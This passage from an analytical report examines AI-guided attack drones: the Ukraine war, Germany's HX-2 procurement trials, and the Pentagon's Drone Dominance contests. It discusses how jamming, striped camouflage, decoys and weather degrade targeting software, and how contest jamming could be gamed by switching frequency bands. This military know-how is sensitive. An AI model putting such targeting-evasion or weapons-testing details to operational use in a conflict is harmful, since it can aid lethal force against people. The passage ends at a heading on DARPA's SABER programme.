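The two accounts are compatible because most of the growth came after the institute's review. Wide use suggests that units find the guidance useful, but it doesn't show how often the drones hit their targets. The software's effect on the war is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's recent improvement much more to combining drones with infantry and artillery than to drones alone.

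### New weak points

Bad weather can disrupt a drone that steers by camera. At a demonstration that The Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred a small attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the target. Smoke, which defenders can produce at will, should cause similar trouble.

Changing a vehicle's appearance, such as by painting stripes on it, is a bigger problem for drone software that searches for vehicles itself than for software that follows a target the pilot has marked. Bold stripes might even make a marked target easier to follow. The Hornet's operator reportedly chooses among objects that AI may have flagged, so the paint could keep a truck from being flagged without hiding it from the operator.

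Russian crews adopted the stripes soon after the middle-strike campaign intensified in spring 2026, and a truck with a swirling pattern appeared within days. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, a Ukrainian drone commander dismissed the paint and promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", though he has an obvious reason to play down its effect. The effect probably varies by drone. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said it depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also carries a thermal camera.

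The defence ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat. CSIS says AI can recognise targets despite decoys and camouflage, but also lists both among the main obstacles to recognition, for software and people alike. Neither gives an error rate. The cheap analogue cameras on most Ukrainian drones limit what any software can do. Bondar said the software still could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

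Developers therefore have to keep retraining their models. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new weapon appears, the Zvook team reportedly needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates all the stations remotely. Collecting pictures of a repainted truck may take longer, because drones have to find and film enough of them.

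### Fibre-optic drones

Both armies have also defeated jamming without AI, by using fibre-optic drones. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia gained an advantage with these drones from mid-2024, while machine vision was still immature, and Ukraine was hurrying to catch up a year later. The Institute for the Study of War notes that wire-guided weapons are decades old and that the drones' simplicity made them easy to mass-produce.

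The pilot of a cable-controlled drone stays in control until impact, so a decoy or a coat of paint has to fool a person rather than targeting software. However, the cable can snag or break, and its weight and cost rise with distance. If cable and spool weighed 100 grams per kilometre (an invented figure), a 10 km flight would need 1 kg of them, leaving less capacity for explosives or batteries. A 200 km flight would need 20 kg, far more than a small quadcopter can lift. An AI guidance module is smaller than a bar of soap and weighs the same however far the drone flies.

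Fibre-optic cable is therefore a serious competitor to AI for short flights against well-defended targets. It is impractical on middle-strike flights, so cameras and onboard software have much less competition there.

### What buyers can learn

How long a weapon kept its advantage depended on what the enemy had to change to counter it. The JDAM kept its advantage for a few weeks and the Excalibur for several months. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, quoted by Kyiv Post, estimated in 2024 that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacement, and that a new weapon is at its best for about two weeks. FPV units have used terminal guidance on a large scale since 2025, so it has already lasted longer. One likely reason is that Russia cannot defeat it just by retuning a jammer.

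The American military's requirements for the Skydio X2 drone did not account for enemy jamming. They dated from the early 2010s, when US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little of it, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies. The X2 struggled against Russian jammers in 2022, a problem Skydio says it had warned about. Over the next two years, the company made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

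Ukraine took a better approach to the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from Shield AI that costs about a million dollars. In 2024, the company flew it on a test range against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200 only after the aircraft had faced the most likely countermeasure in this way. One range test and one mission are too few to establish a success rate.

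For cheaper drones, Ukraine increasingly buys guidance modules separately from the airframe, so it can replace either without redesigning the other. The defence ministry also lets approved companies train their models on a shared collection of labelled battlefield footage inside a protected system. It can check a model without relying on the vendor's figures by using a separate set of test images, which includes tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

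Buyers should order hardware they can't update in small batches. Suppose an army uses 1,000 drones a month and a countermeasure makes the current model useless at some unpredictable moment. On average, half a batch will still be in storage, which is 6,000 drones if the army orders a year's supply and 1,500 if it orders every three months. At $500 each, the smaller orders reduce the average loss by $2.25 million, which the buyer can weigh against higher unit prices and the risk of running out.

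A military can buy drones in small batches and still buy many of them. Ukraine can now produce 10 million a year, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025). A factory that makes thousands of drones a day can change the radio or camera in the next day's production if the contract allows it and units at the front report failures quickly. The KSE paper also finds that American purchasing is still constrained by systems designed for complex, long-cycle programmes.

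## Germany's purchase of the HX-2 attack drone

The HX-2 is an AI-equipped loitering munition made by the Munich company Helsing. Germany could not test it in combat itself, so it relied on training-ground trials and reports from Ukraine, which disagreed. The drone hit its target almost every time in the trials, but a Ukrainian document that reached the German defence ministry recorded 5 hits in 14 missions at the front. Parliament still approved a first purchase of more than 4,000 drones in February 2026, with conditions.

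### What Helsing advertised

The HX-2 is a 12 kg aircraft with X-shaped wings and four electric motors, launched from a catapult. Helsing (2024) gave its range as up to 100 km and promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance". Company material quoted by Janes called the drone "immune" to electronic warfare.

According to Kyiv Post, three AI functions are supposed to let the HX-2 operate despite jamming: midcourse guidance, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance. A drone with all three could in principle fly its route, find a target and dive on it after losing contact with its crew.

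According to a text from the procurement office of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, munitions like the HX-2 attack after a decision by the operator (CPM Defence Network, *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab*, 2026). Under that rule, the HX-2 is not immune to jamming, even if all its software works. As with Ukraine's FPV drones, jamming can still stop the attack if it breaks the link before the operator has approved a target.

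### Trials in Germany and Kenya, 2025

The Bundeswehr announced its first two contracts for loitering munitions on 17 April 2025. Janes reported that troops would get a large number early and test them for a year, and that the leadership would then decide whether to buy more or look at other suppliers. By July a Bundeswehr technical centre was testing the HX-2. Fiorenza reported in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* that, according to Helsing's sales chief, the military had moved its trials forward to finish by the end of the year.

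A comparative trial followed in October at the Munster training area. The HX-2 reportedly scored 17 hits in 17 launches, while the Virtus, from the Berlin start-up Stark Defence, missed twice. The Bundeswehr kept the results secret, so these counts come from press leaks, which Kohanets and Frolova summarise in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. The drones carried no live warheads, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report that Tobias Pflüger quotes in a critical article for the German anti-militarist group IMI. The testers wanted to measure accuracy, assess the software and introduce future operators to the system. None of these accounts mentions jamming.

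The British Army tried the HX-2 in Kenya at about the same time. *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) reports 15 launches. Helsing's staff made the first and Scottish infantry made the rest, which is good evidence that ordinary soldiers can learn to use the drone. The Jerusalem Post appears to place Helsing's 17 hits in Kenya, but that is two more than the number of launches, so someone has probably confused Kenya with Munster.

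In December, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, said that both the HX-2 and the Virtus had more than a 90% probability of destroying their targets, and that this was enough to start buying. He did not give the number of launches or describe any jamming. Bundeswehr video from the Altmark range showed an attack on a truck-sized target. An official statement added that every manufacturer taking part had scored direct hits, which does not show how often they missed.

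### The record from the Ukrainian front

Ukrainian soldiers were testing the HX-2 in combat during the same months, with Helsing staff beside them. The accounts that leaked in January 2026 describe much worse results than the German accounts, but the two sets measure different things.

Only 25% of the HX-2s took off in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, according to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 that Bloomberg obtained and Kyiv Post summarised. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult. According to the presentation, the drones for Ukraine also lacked all the components needed for the three AI functions. RBC-Ukraine reported that three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front repeatedly cut the link to the operators.

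If the presentation is right about the missing components, the tests would show that Helsing sent drones to the front before the advertised functions were ready. They would show little about how well Helsing's AI resists jamming, because the drones were tested without it. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that a high share of launches had failed. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the document.

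Helsing (2026) also replied that the unit which tested the HX-2 had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that more than six units wanted to order it. A unit would probably not ask for that many if it expected three in four to fail to launch from the catapult. But the German government pays for the drones, so a request costs the unit very little.

According to the Ukrainian document, the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 missions. *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a POLITICO report republished by the research centre ECCI, attributes most of the failures to technical problems rather than Russian countermeasures. The video link was unstable and the drone had trouble acquiring targets. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Die Welt, adds that rigid controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

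Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% to Russian jamming. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the ground, because jamming and a poor transmitter both make the picture break up. A buyer needs to know the cause because Helsing can replace a poor transmitter once, but the Russians will keep changing their jammers.

Helsing answered that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for reliable conclusions, and that hit rates normally fall in combat.

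Pflüger quotes a third account, from a soldier whom Die Welt calls Jura. He said about 40% of his unit's missions ended in hits or near hits. Almost a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or were lost in flight to jamming or defects, and about 15% were shot down or failed to track the target. These figures leave about a quarter of the missions unexplained, and they may include the HF-1, Helsing's older and simpler drone.

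Nobody has said whether the 14 missions include drones that failed to launch from the catapult. If they do, a crew that sets up 100 drones can expect about 36 hits. If they don't, and only a quarter of drones launch, the crew can expect about nine.

### Pokrovsk and Lithuania, 2026

*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes a reporter's outing with an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, where soldiers were testing the drone in March. The crew had chosen the day for its clear weather, but the motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. Then clouds moved in, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew gave up. On their next mission, without the reporter, they hit a truck and had video of the strike. The soldiers attributed this success to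 better weather.

The crew's commander said the HX-2 could pick out targets by itself and, once the pilot had confirmed one, continue flying autonomously. By then, the drone evidently had at least some of the AI functions it had been missing. He also said that it was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones, and could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. A burnt-out truck can therefore act as a decoy unless the pilot notices.

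Helsing told Deutsche Welle that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to Russia's changing jamming. When asked in late April for the current hit rate, it did not answer. The unit's senior sergeant still wanted to keep using the drone. He recalled that the HF-1 had also started badly, but hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk after Helsing improved it. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports a much higher hit rate for the HX-2, about 80% of launches, but gives no count. That figure comes from soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade in a Ukrainian state media video.

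The US Army tested HX-2 drones supplied by Helsing in Lithuania during Project Flytrap, an exercise with drones and defences against them. In June, the army reported 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the HX-2 found and tracked targets "even under jamming", according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*, from a European defence newsletter.

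The Lithuanian result is the best for Helsing because it is the only favourable count that involved jamming. The extent of the jamming is unclear because the army published neither the power of its jammers nor the number of flights that encountered them. Jamming over the last 200 metres tests terminal guidance, while jamming over the last 20 km also tests navigation. The count also depends on the definition of a hit. Under Jura's rule, which includes near hits, it would be 17 out of 17.

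### What 14 or 17 launches can show

A small trial leaves a wide range of possible hit rates. Statisticians express this range as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of trials.

| Trial | Hits | Hit rate | 95% interval | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% | None reported |
| Ukrainian front, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% | Present, amount unknown |
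| Lithuania, 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% | Present, amount unknown |

Helsing is right that 14 missions are too few to establish the hit rate, which could be as low as one in eight or as high as nearly two in three. But its own best results have the same problem, since a drone that misses one time in five could still score 17 hits out of 17.

Fourteen missions are still enough to show that Breuer's figure did not measure the performance of the drones Ukraine was flying. A drone that hits 90% of the time would score five or fewer hits in only about one in 800,000 sets of 14 missions.

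Chance alone is a poor explanation for why the Ukrainians had worse results than the Americans in Lithuania. If the 31 results (20 hits and 11 misses) were divided at random, with 14 going to Ukraine and 17 to Lithuania, a split at least as unlikely as the real one would occur about 0.7% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.007).

The test does not show what caused the difference. In Ukraine the crews were under threat and the Russians were trying to defeat the drone, while in Lithuania the operators were not under fire. Helsing was also changing the drone in the months between the two sets of flights. The intervals may also be too narrow, because several launches by one crew on one cloudy afternoon are not independent. To isolate the effect of jamming, a tester would have to fly one version of the drone with the same crews and switch the jammer on or off at random.

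None of these trials had enough launches to prove a high hit rate. A buyer who wants 95% confidence that the drone hits at least 90% of the time needs 29 hits without a miss, because a drone with a 90% hit rate would do so just under 5% of the time (0.9^29). A trial that allows misses needs more launches. The same calculation gave 59 trials for adversarial patches.

| Misses allowed | Launches needed | Chance that a drone with a true hit rate of 95% passes |
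|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The last column matters to manufacturers because short trials can fail good drones as well as support exaggerated claims about doubtful ones. A drone with a true hit rate of 95% would fail the 29-launch trial more than three-quarters of the time.

The Munster and Lithuania trials together produced 32 hits in 34 launches, well short of the 61 launches required when there are two misses. Even if all 15 launches in Kenya hit, the total would be 47 hits in 49 launches, which is still too few launches, and it would combine trials with jamming and trials apparently without it.

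Germany could afford a proper test of the HX-2. The contract averages about €62,000 per drone, including equipment and training, so 61 launches would cost about €3.8 million, or 1.4% of the first order. Running the trial three times (in clear weather, under jamming, and under jamming with low cloud) would cost about 4% of the order.

### What parliament approved

The budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, must approve military contracts above €25 million. The ministry proposed framework agreements that began at about €270 million for each company and could have grown to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to DroneXL (2026). Helsing's share would pay for 4,350 HX-2s, simulators and other equipment, with options for up to 20,000 more drones. POLITICO reported that 15% of the contract value, about €40 million, was due in advance. Two officials told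 POLITICO that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian results into account, but did not say how.

The committee approved the first orders on 25 February and capped each company at €1 billion. Accounts differ on what the ministry must do before ordering more. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* says it needs approval for every further order. Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) says it needs approval only above the cap, while Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement* mentions a duty to report back before additional purchases. The difference is large because, at the initial price, the room under Helsing's cap would pay for about 12,000 more drones.

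Another condition, qualification, matters more for the first order. Qualification is the formal proof that a weapon is safe and works as specified, and the Bundestag allows the military to buy drones for regular service only after they pass it. As late as November, the firm orders covered only munitions for the qualification tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). The contracts also contain termination criteria and "innovation clauses", which are meant to cope with how quickly drones change.

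The committee approved a third supplier on 15 April 2026, when it cleared the purchase of Rheinmetall's FV-014, Janes reported. The Bundeswehr continued to test the first two suppliers' loitering munitions. At the Ohrdruf training area that month, it used them with reconnaissance drones against fixed and moving targets, in more complex scenarios than in December. SPARTANAT (2026) calls the results positive but gives no hit rate.

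In November the HX-2 hit hard targets with live warheads at the Meppen proving ground. The procurement office says these tests had to show that the drones reliably hit their targets and that the warheads work properly, but it did not publish the number of shots. Overall qualification was still under way, but the office planned first deliveries and troop training before the end of 2026, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). Germany's armoured brigade in Lithuania is due to receive the drones from 2027.

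### The rival Virtus

The Virtus has a range of over 130 km and can fly for up to 90 minutes, according to STARK (2026). It takes off and lands vertically, so troops can reuse it in training. At about €270 million for 2,200 drones, each costs roughly €123,000. That is twice the price of an HX-2, though the two contracts may not include the same equipment.

The Virtus had a poor early record. Besides the misses at Munster, it missed on both strike attempts in Kenya, where one drone's battery caught fire on impact. Stark replied that progress comes from "testing often, learning quickly", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. The Virtus then passed its live-warhead tests at the end of August, more than two months before the HX-2.

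If the ministry had chosen a single winner in October 2025, it would almost certainly have dropped the Virtus on very little evidence. Two misses in two attempts are compatible with a true hit rate as high as 84%. Bloomberg reported that Germany split the order partly to avoid depending on one supplier. The split also protected the ministry against misleading results from its small trials.

### Did Germany buy too early?

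Pflüger argued just before the vote that neither drone was ready for series production, and the evidence at the time supports him. The Bundeswehr had not yet finished testing either drone with live warheads. Its most senior officer had called a 90% hit rate sufficient without publishing the launch data behind it, and the only count from combat was 5 hits out of 14. No public trial had confirmed Helsing's advertised claim that the HX-2 could withstand jamming.

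But the Bundestag released money only for munitions to test and made the rest depend on the results. A military can't run 61-launch trials without buying drones that may be destroyed, and a contract gives the manufacturer a reason to fix what fails. Even the full first order of 4,350 drones is small by wartime standards. Helsing's sales chief estimated that Germany would need 120,000 HX-2s for the first 60 days of a war, a rate that would use up the order in about two days. He has an interest in a high estimate, but even at a tenth of that rate the order would last only about three weeks.

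The staged reading therefore fits the contracts better, provided that the qualification tests include jamming. The Bundeswehr's public account of the tests covers accuracy, flight behaviour and the warhead, but does not mention jamming. If the secret test plan also leaves it out, the HX-2 could pass every stage and still do as badly against a Russian jammer as it did in 2025. Officials will also be reluctant to fail the Lithuania brigade's drones in mid-2027, because the brigade is supposed to be fully operational by the end of that year.

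The innovation clauses should let Helsing change the drone as the Russians adapt, but any major change after qualification should trigger at least a short repeat trial under jamming.

Much of the missing evidence could come from Ukraine at almost no extra cost. Helsing said in January that it was delivering several hundred drones a month there, and Germany pays for them. If Ukrainian crews recorded the drone's version, the weather, any jamming and the result for 300 launches, the records would give the overall hit rate to within about six percentage points. Germany could make such records a condition of the next delivery.

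## The Pentagon's drone contests: buying in stages, with jamming added later

Germany chose its attack drones after a few launches and relied on qualification tests to resolve the remaining doubts. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program instead chooses repeatedly, through four contests about six months apart. It buys small one-way attack drones, mostly the FPV type common in Ukraine. Each contest is harder than the last and leads to a larger order. The organisers added jamming only in the second contest, after planning a first order of about 30,000 drones.

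### How the programme buys

The programme has $1.1 billion, far less than the Pentagon's 2027 request for drones. The official notice, reprinted as SAM Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Phase I* (2025), describes an advance market commitment, in which the Pentagon announces quantities and prices beforehand and companies decide whether they can build a drone for that money. The companies carry the development risk, because the government pays a fixed price only for drones that arrive and pass inspection.

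In each contest, which the Pentagon calls a Gauntlet, soldiers fly the drones and the organisers publish the ranking. West and Metz told the Senate in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that they would cut the number of winners from 12 in the first phase to between three and five in the fourth. Orders are supposed to grow from 30,000 to 150,000 drones per phase while the target price falls from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). Companies that lose one contest can enter the next.

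An earlier programme, Replicator, also aimed at speed and volume. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 and promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. By most accounts it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon then passed the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Replicator kept some of its selections secret, so a rejected company could not see which system had been chosen over its own. Drone Dominance buys simpler drones and publishes the winners' names.

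### Gauntlet I

The first contest ran from 18 February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. About 25 companies took part, and soldiers flew roughly 800 sorties after two hours' training on each drone. In the long-distance mission, they looked for stationary targets at 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 km. In the urban mission, they attacked a target in a built-up area, sometimes one room deep inside a building. Companies could also enter an unranked live-fire event with their own pilots.

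According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, the organisers combined results from the two ranked missions with the soldiers' opinions and an estimate of how many drones each company could make. After each mission they asked the soldiers whether they would take the drone into battle. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said the answers correlated with every other measure (Zoldi, *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*).

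Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's SkyFall, won with 99.3 points out of 100, ahead of Neros with 87.5 and Napatree with 80.3. Skycutter's score includes factory capacity and personal preference, so it isn't a hit rate. The company came first in long-distance strikes, second in the urban mission and third in the soldiers' ratings, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

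DroneXL (2026) argues that the 12-point lead was not noise. That may be right, but noise could have decided the order further down, where seven of the 11 winners finished within 2.9 points of each other. Each company averaged about 32 sorties, spread over several missions, and Metz acknowledged that weather and differences between pilots affected the results. The order mattered because rank determined how many drones each company sold.

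No published official account describes deliberate jamming at Fort Benning. The notice doesn't mention it, and West and Metz told senators only that counter-drone measures would "increase" in later phases. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the long-distance mission took place "in a non-jamming environment", but doesn't describe the urban mission that way. Metz indicated that companies should expect jamming in the second contest.

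Georgia's pine trees weakened the radio signals anyway. Metz called this unintended but useful, and said some of the best drones used fibre-optic cable. Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) identifies Skycutter's entry as the Shrike 10-F, which can be flown by cable. Skycutter, the winner, was therefore probably among the entrants least likely to fail against a jammer, but the contest provided much less evidence about how the ten companies ranked below it would perform.

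### The rules for Gauntlet II

The second contest had separate rankings for long-range strikes (5 to 20 km) and close-quarters assaults (under 2 km). S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program*, issued through a Navy contracting channel for prototypes, sets the rules and requires drones in both categories to withstand jamming and the loss of communications and satellite navigation. The organisers called performance in such conditions "paramount" but kept the scoring formula secret.

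They also limited the advantage of fibre by requiring every drone to have a wireless link, and drones with a cable to fly both with and without the cable. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, an official explained that an army that bought only cable-controlled drones would depend on a single method of control, and on a supply of cable that costs $100 or $1,000 a spool depending on its source.

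The minimum standards were less demanding. To stay in the June qualifier, a long-range drone had to fly 10 km, and the rules for that threshold do not mention jamming. A close-quarters drone had to enter a building through a window and reach an adjacent room amid radio noise like a city's, which is a weaker test than deliberate jamming. Jamming could still affect who advanced, because the organisers ranked the entrants on a series of increasingly difficult tests.

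The qualifier at Camp Grayling, Michigan, attracted 49 companies with 79 systems. The best companies then had to deliver 120 drones on time. Any that failed would be disqualified and lose payment for the drones.

### A Ukrainian company plays the enemy

Nineteen companies reached the final at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers flew 1,858 sorties. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company, supplied jammers and equipment for intercepting the drones' video. The company said its systems had affected every radio-controlled drone in the relevant part of the contest (Safronov, 2026, *Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Systems from Phantom Defense Tested in USA*).

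"Affected" could mean anything from a flickering picture to a crash. Phantom Defense sells jammers, so it has an interest in the broad wording. Nobody has published results for individual drones. The company also said that American limits on radio frequencies made the tests unlike combat in Ukraine. It gave examples of interference with control and video links but did not mention satellite navigation, so it is unclear how fully the final included the navigation denial that the rules described.

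The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that runs the programme, emphasised a different result. All 11 long-range entries reached 15 km, while only 24% of the drones in Gauntlet I had reached 10 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The drones probably improved, but part of the change comes from selection. Every company in the first contest had to try the long-distance mission, including those with drones built for indoor use. In the second, companies chose their mission, and the qualifier had already removed long-range drones that couldn't fly 10 km.

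The ranking changed a great deal.

| Company | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II, long range | Gauntlet II, close quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perennial Autonomy | Not in the ranking | 1st | Not listed |
| Hyperscale | Not listed | 2nd | Not listed |
| Neros | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Skycutter | 1st | 4th | Outside the top five |
| Swarm Defense Technologies | No order | 5th | Not listed |
| ORQA US | Not listed | Outside the top five | 2nd |
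| XTEND Reality | No order | Not listed | 3rd |
| Vector | No order | Not listed | 4th |
| ModalAI | 4th | Not listed | 5th |

Only three of the original 11 winners placed again. Three companies that had won nothing in March were successful in September, which is good evidence that letting losers return was worthwhile. (Perennial had meanwhile taken over Napatree's order from the first contest.)

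Jamming may have caused some of these changes, but longer distances, separate rankings, a ban on Chinese motors and batteries, and six months of engineering could also explain them. Skycutter may have fallen from first to fourth because the organisers reduced the advantage of its cable, or because its rivals got better.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, plus $3,250 per munition. The first-place company in either category gets an order for 8,000 drones, and the fifth-place company gets an order for 4,000. Neros will supply 14,000 and Perennial 8,000, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026).

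### Did AI help the winners?

The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and describes them as AI-enabled, but the rules for Gauntlet II did not require AI. They listed features that could distinguish an entrant: target recognition, software that keeps a drone locked on its target, and the ability to continue after losing the radio link. The organisers expected drones with such features to do better than simple ones that a pilot steers throughout.

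Among the winners, Neros said its Archer AI has terminal guidance, and Perennial credited its drones with "precise, autonomous engagement" under heavily contested conditions. Metz had already said that many successful attacks in Gauntlet I used some form of automated terminal guidance.

None of this shows that AI raised their scores. The companies' statements are advertising, and Metz gave no count of unsuccessful attacks that also used guidance. Auterion, known for its drone autonomy software, entered the long-range category and finished outside the top five. The public ranking also combines flying performance with soldiers' opinions and supply chains, so a company could rank well for reasons unrelated to its software.

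The organisers could separate the guidance software's contribution against jamming from its general usefulness by flying the same drone with guidance on and off, and with the jammer on and off. Suppose guidance raises the hit rate from 80% to 85% without jamming, and from 20% to 70% with it. The software's contribution against jamming would then be 45 points, the difference between a 50-point gain and a 5-point gain. Gauntlet II averaged about 80 sorties for each of its 23 entries, enough to detect a difference that large if the organisers divided the sorties evenly among the four conditions.

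### What buying in stages saves

A hypothetical example shows what the programme gains by buying in stages and loses by adding jamming late. Suppose there is a 40% chance that jamming would defeat a given drone design, and that a jamming test always reveals this. A military that buys 90,000 drones at once without testing them against jamming wastes 36,000 on average. If it buys 30,000 first, then tests against jamming and buys the other 60,000 only from designs that pass, it wastes 12,000 on average. At $5,000 per drone, staging saves $120 million, and including jamming in the first test would save the remaining $60 million.

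The actual loss is probably smaller, because soldiers can still train with a drone that would fail against a Russian jammer, and Metz wanted the first purchase partly to push the services to change their training and organisation. A new radio might also make some designs resistant to jamming. But the drones become a liability if a commander sends them to war because they are already in stock.

In June 2025, DIU flew long-range attack drones from two American companies against jammers in Alaska. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports that one repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, while the other missed its target and caught fire. DIU had not yet worked out how much of this was due to jamming and how much to faulty software. Still, the trial was a strong argument for including at least an unscored jamming test at Fort Benning eight months later.

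Late deliveries have complicated the staging, because the companies were supposed to finish the first order before the second contest produced its winners. By 25 August the programme's tracker showed 22,320 drones on order, well short of the 30,000 that officials had announced, and 13,440 delivered. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames the delays on a shortage of parts that meet American rules against Chinese components.

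Two of the three companies that had finished delivering, Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace, then missed the top five in Gauntlet II. Together they had delivered 3,920 drones, worth nearly $20 million at the target price, though inspectors had not yet accepted the Ukrainian company's batch. This result does not mean that their drones failed under jamming, but the Pentagon might not have chosen its most punctual suppliers after a harder test.

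### Too few places to jam

Adding jamming to the first contest would have required a suitable test site. Only two American sites, White Sands in New Mexico and the Nevada Test and Training Range, regularly host exercises that jam both mobile-phone and GPS signals, according to Defense One's *Special operators seek expanded electronic, drone warfare test sites in the US* (2025). GPS jamming can disrupt airliners and telephone networks, so the aviation and communications regulators have to be involved, whereas an enemy can test its drones on the front line in Ukraine without involving them.

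Small companies have had even less access to realistic testing than the military. Albon (2025) found in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most of the firms in the Alaska trial had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. So a drone maker could win an order without ever having seen its product jammed.

The government has since removed some of the obstacles. In July 2026, the FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026) clarified that a company with an experimental licence may jam the control links of its own drones. The ruling does not cover satellite navigation. In August, the Army opened four American ranges and one in Morocco to private companies. It also announced a week of jamming at Camp Grayling, similar to that in Ukraine, which it expects to repeat every quarter (U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private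 industry for rapid innovation* (2026)). The first week began on 13 September, too late to help companies prepare for Gauntlet II.

More range time alone won't make the jamming realistic, because the Pentagon's current equipment has limited ability to reproduce contested conditions. The Pentagon acknowledged this in a 2026 solicitation, copied by FedOps, for a powerful steerable GPS jammer.

### Passing the test and adapting to the enemy

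Frequency limits also make the contest easier to beat. If regulators allow jamming on only two of the five frequency bands a drone could use, a company that learns which two can move its control link to a third. It would pass without building a more resistant drone, and a Russian jammer would have no such limits. The organisers reduced this risk by keeping the full scenarios secret, but companies that have flown in one contest will know more about the next. Phantom Defense has been invited to further tests, so the organisers should make sure it changes its methods, or add a second opponent.

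A ranking also reflects only how a drone performed at the time of the contest. Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected at the March hearing that Ukrainian producers change their drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon holds a contest every six months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rules encourage companies to improve their drones between contests. But the published scores do not show which companies improve quickly, and a buyer needs to know that because radios in Ukraine go out of date within months.

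In Alaska, DIU officials watched whether companies whose drones failed could return the next day with something better. A Gauntlet could test this ability under controlled conditions. The organisers would jam one set of frequencies, switch to another without warning, and give each company three days to respond before its drones flew again. They could publish the hit rates before the switch, just after it and three days later. A drone that scores 80%, 30% and 75% may be a better purchase than one that scores 60% throughout, if its maker can keep responding that fast.

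For the programme's third phase, with flights expected in spring 2027, the organisers plan to provide a longer-lasting test environment, possibly with GPS jamming, where companies can adapt in weeks. They plan to make continuous improvement a main criterion in the fourth phase. By then the Pentagon will have chosen the makers of the first 90,000 drones, so those orders should also give it the right to demand new radios and software.

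## DARPA's SABER programme: an attack team for battlefield AI

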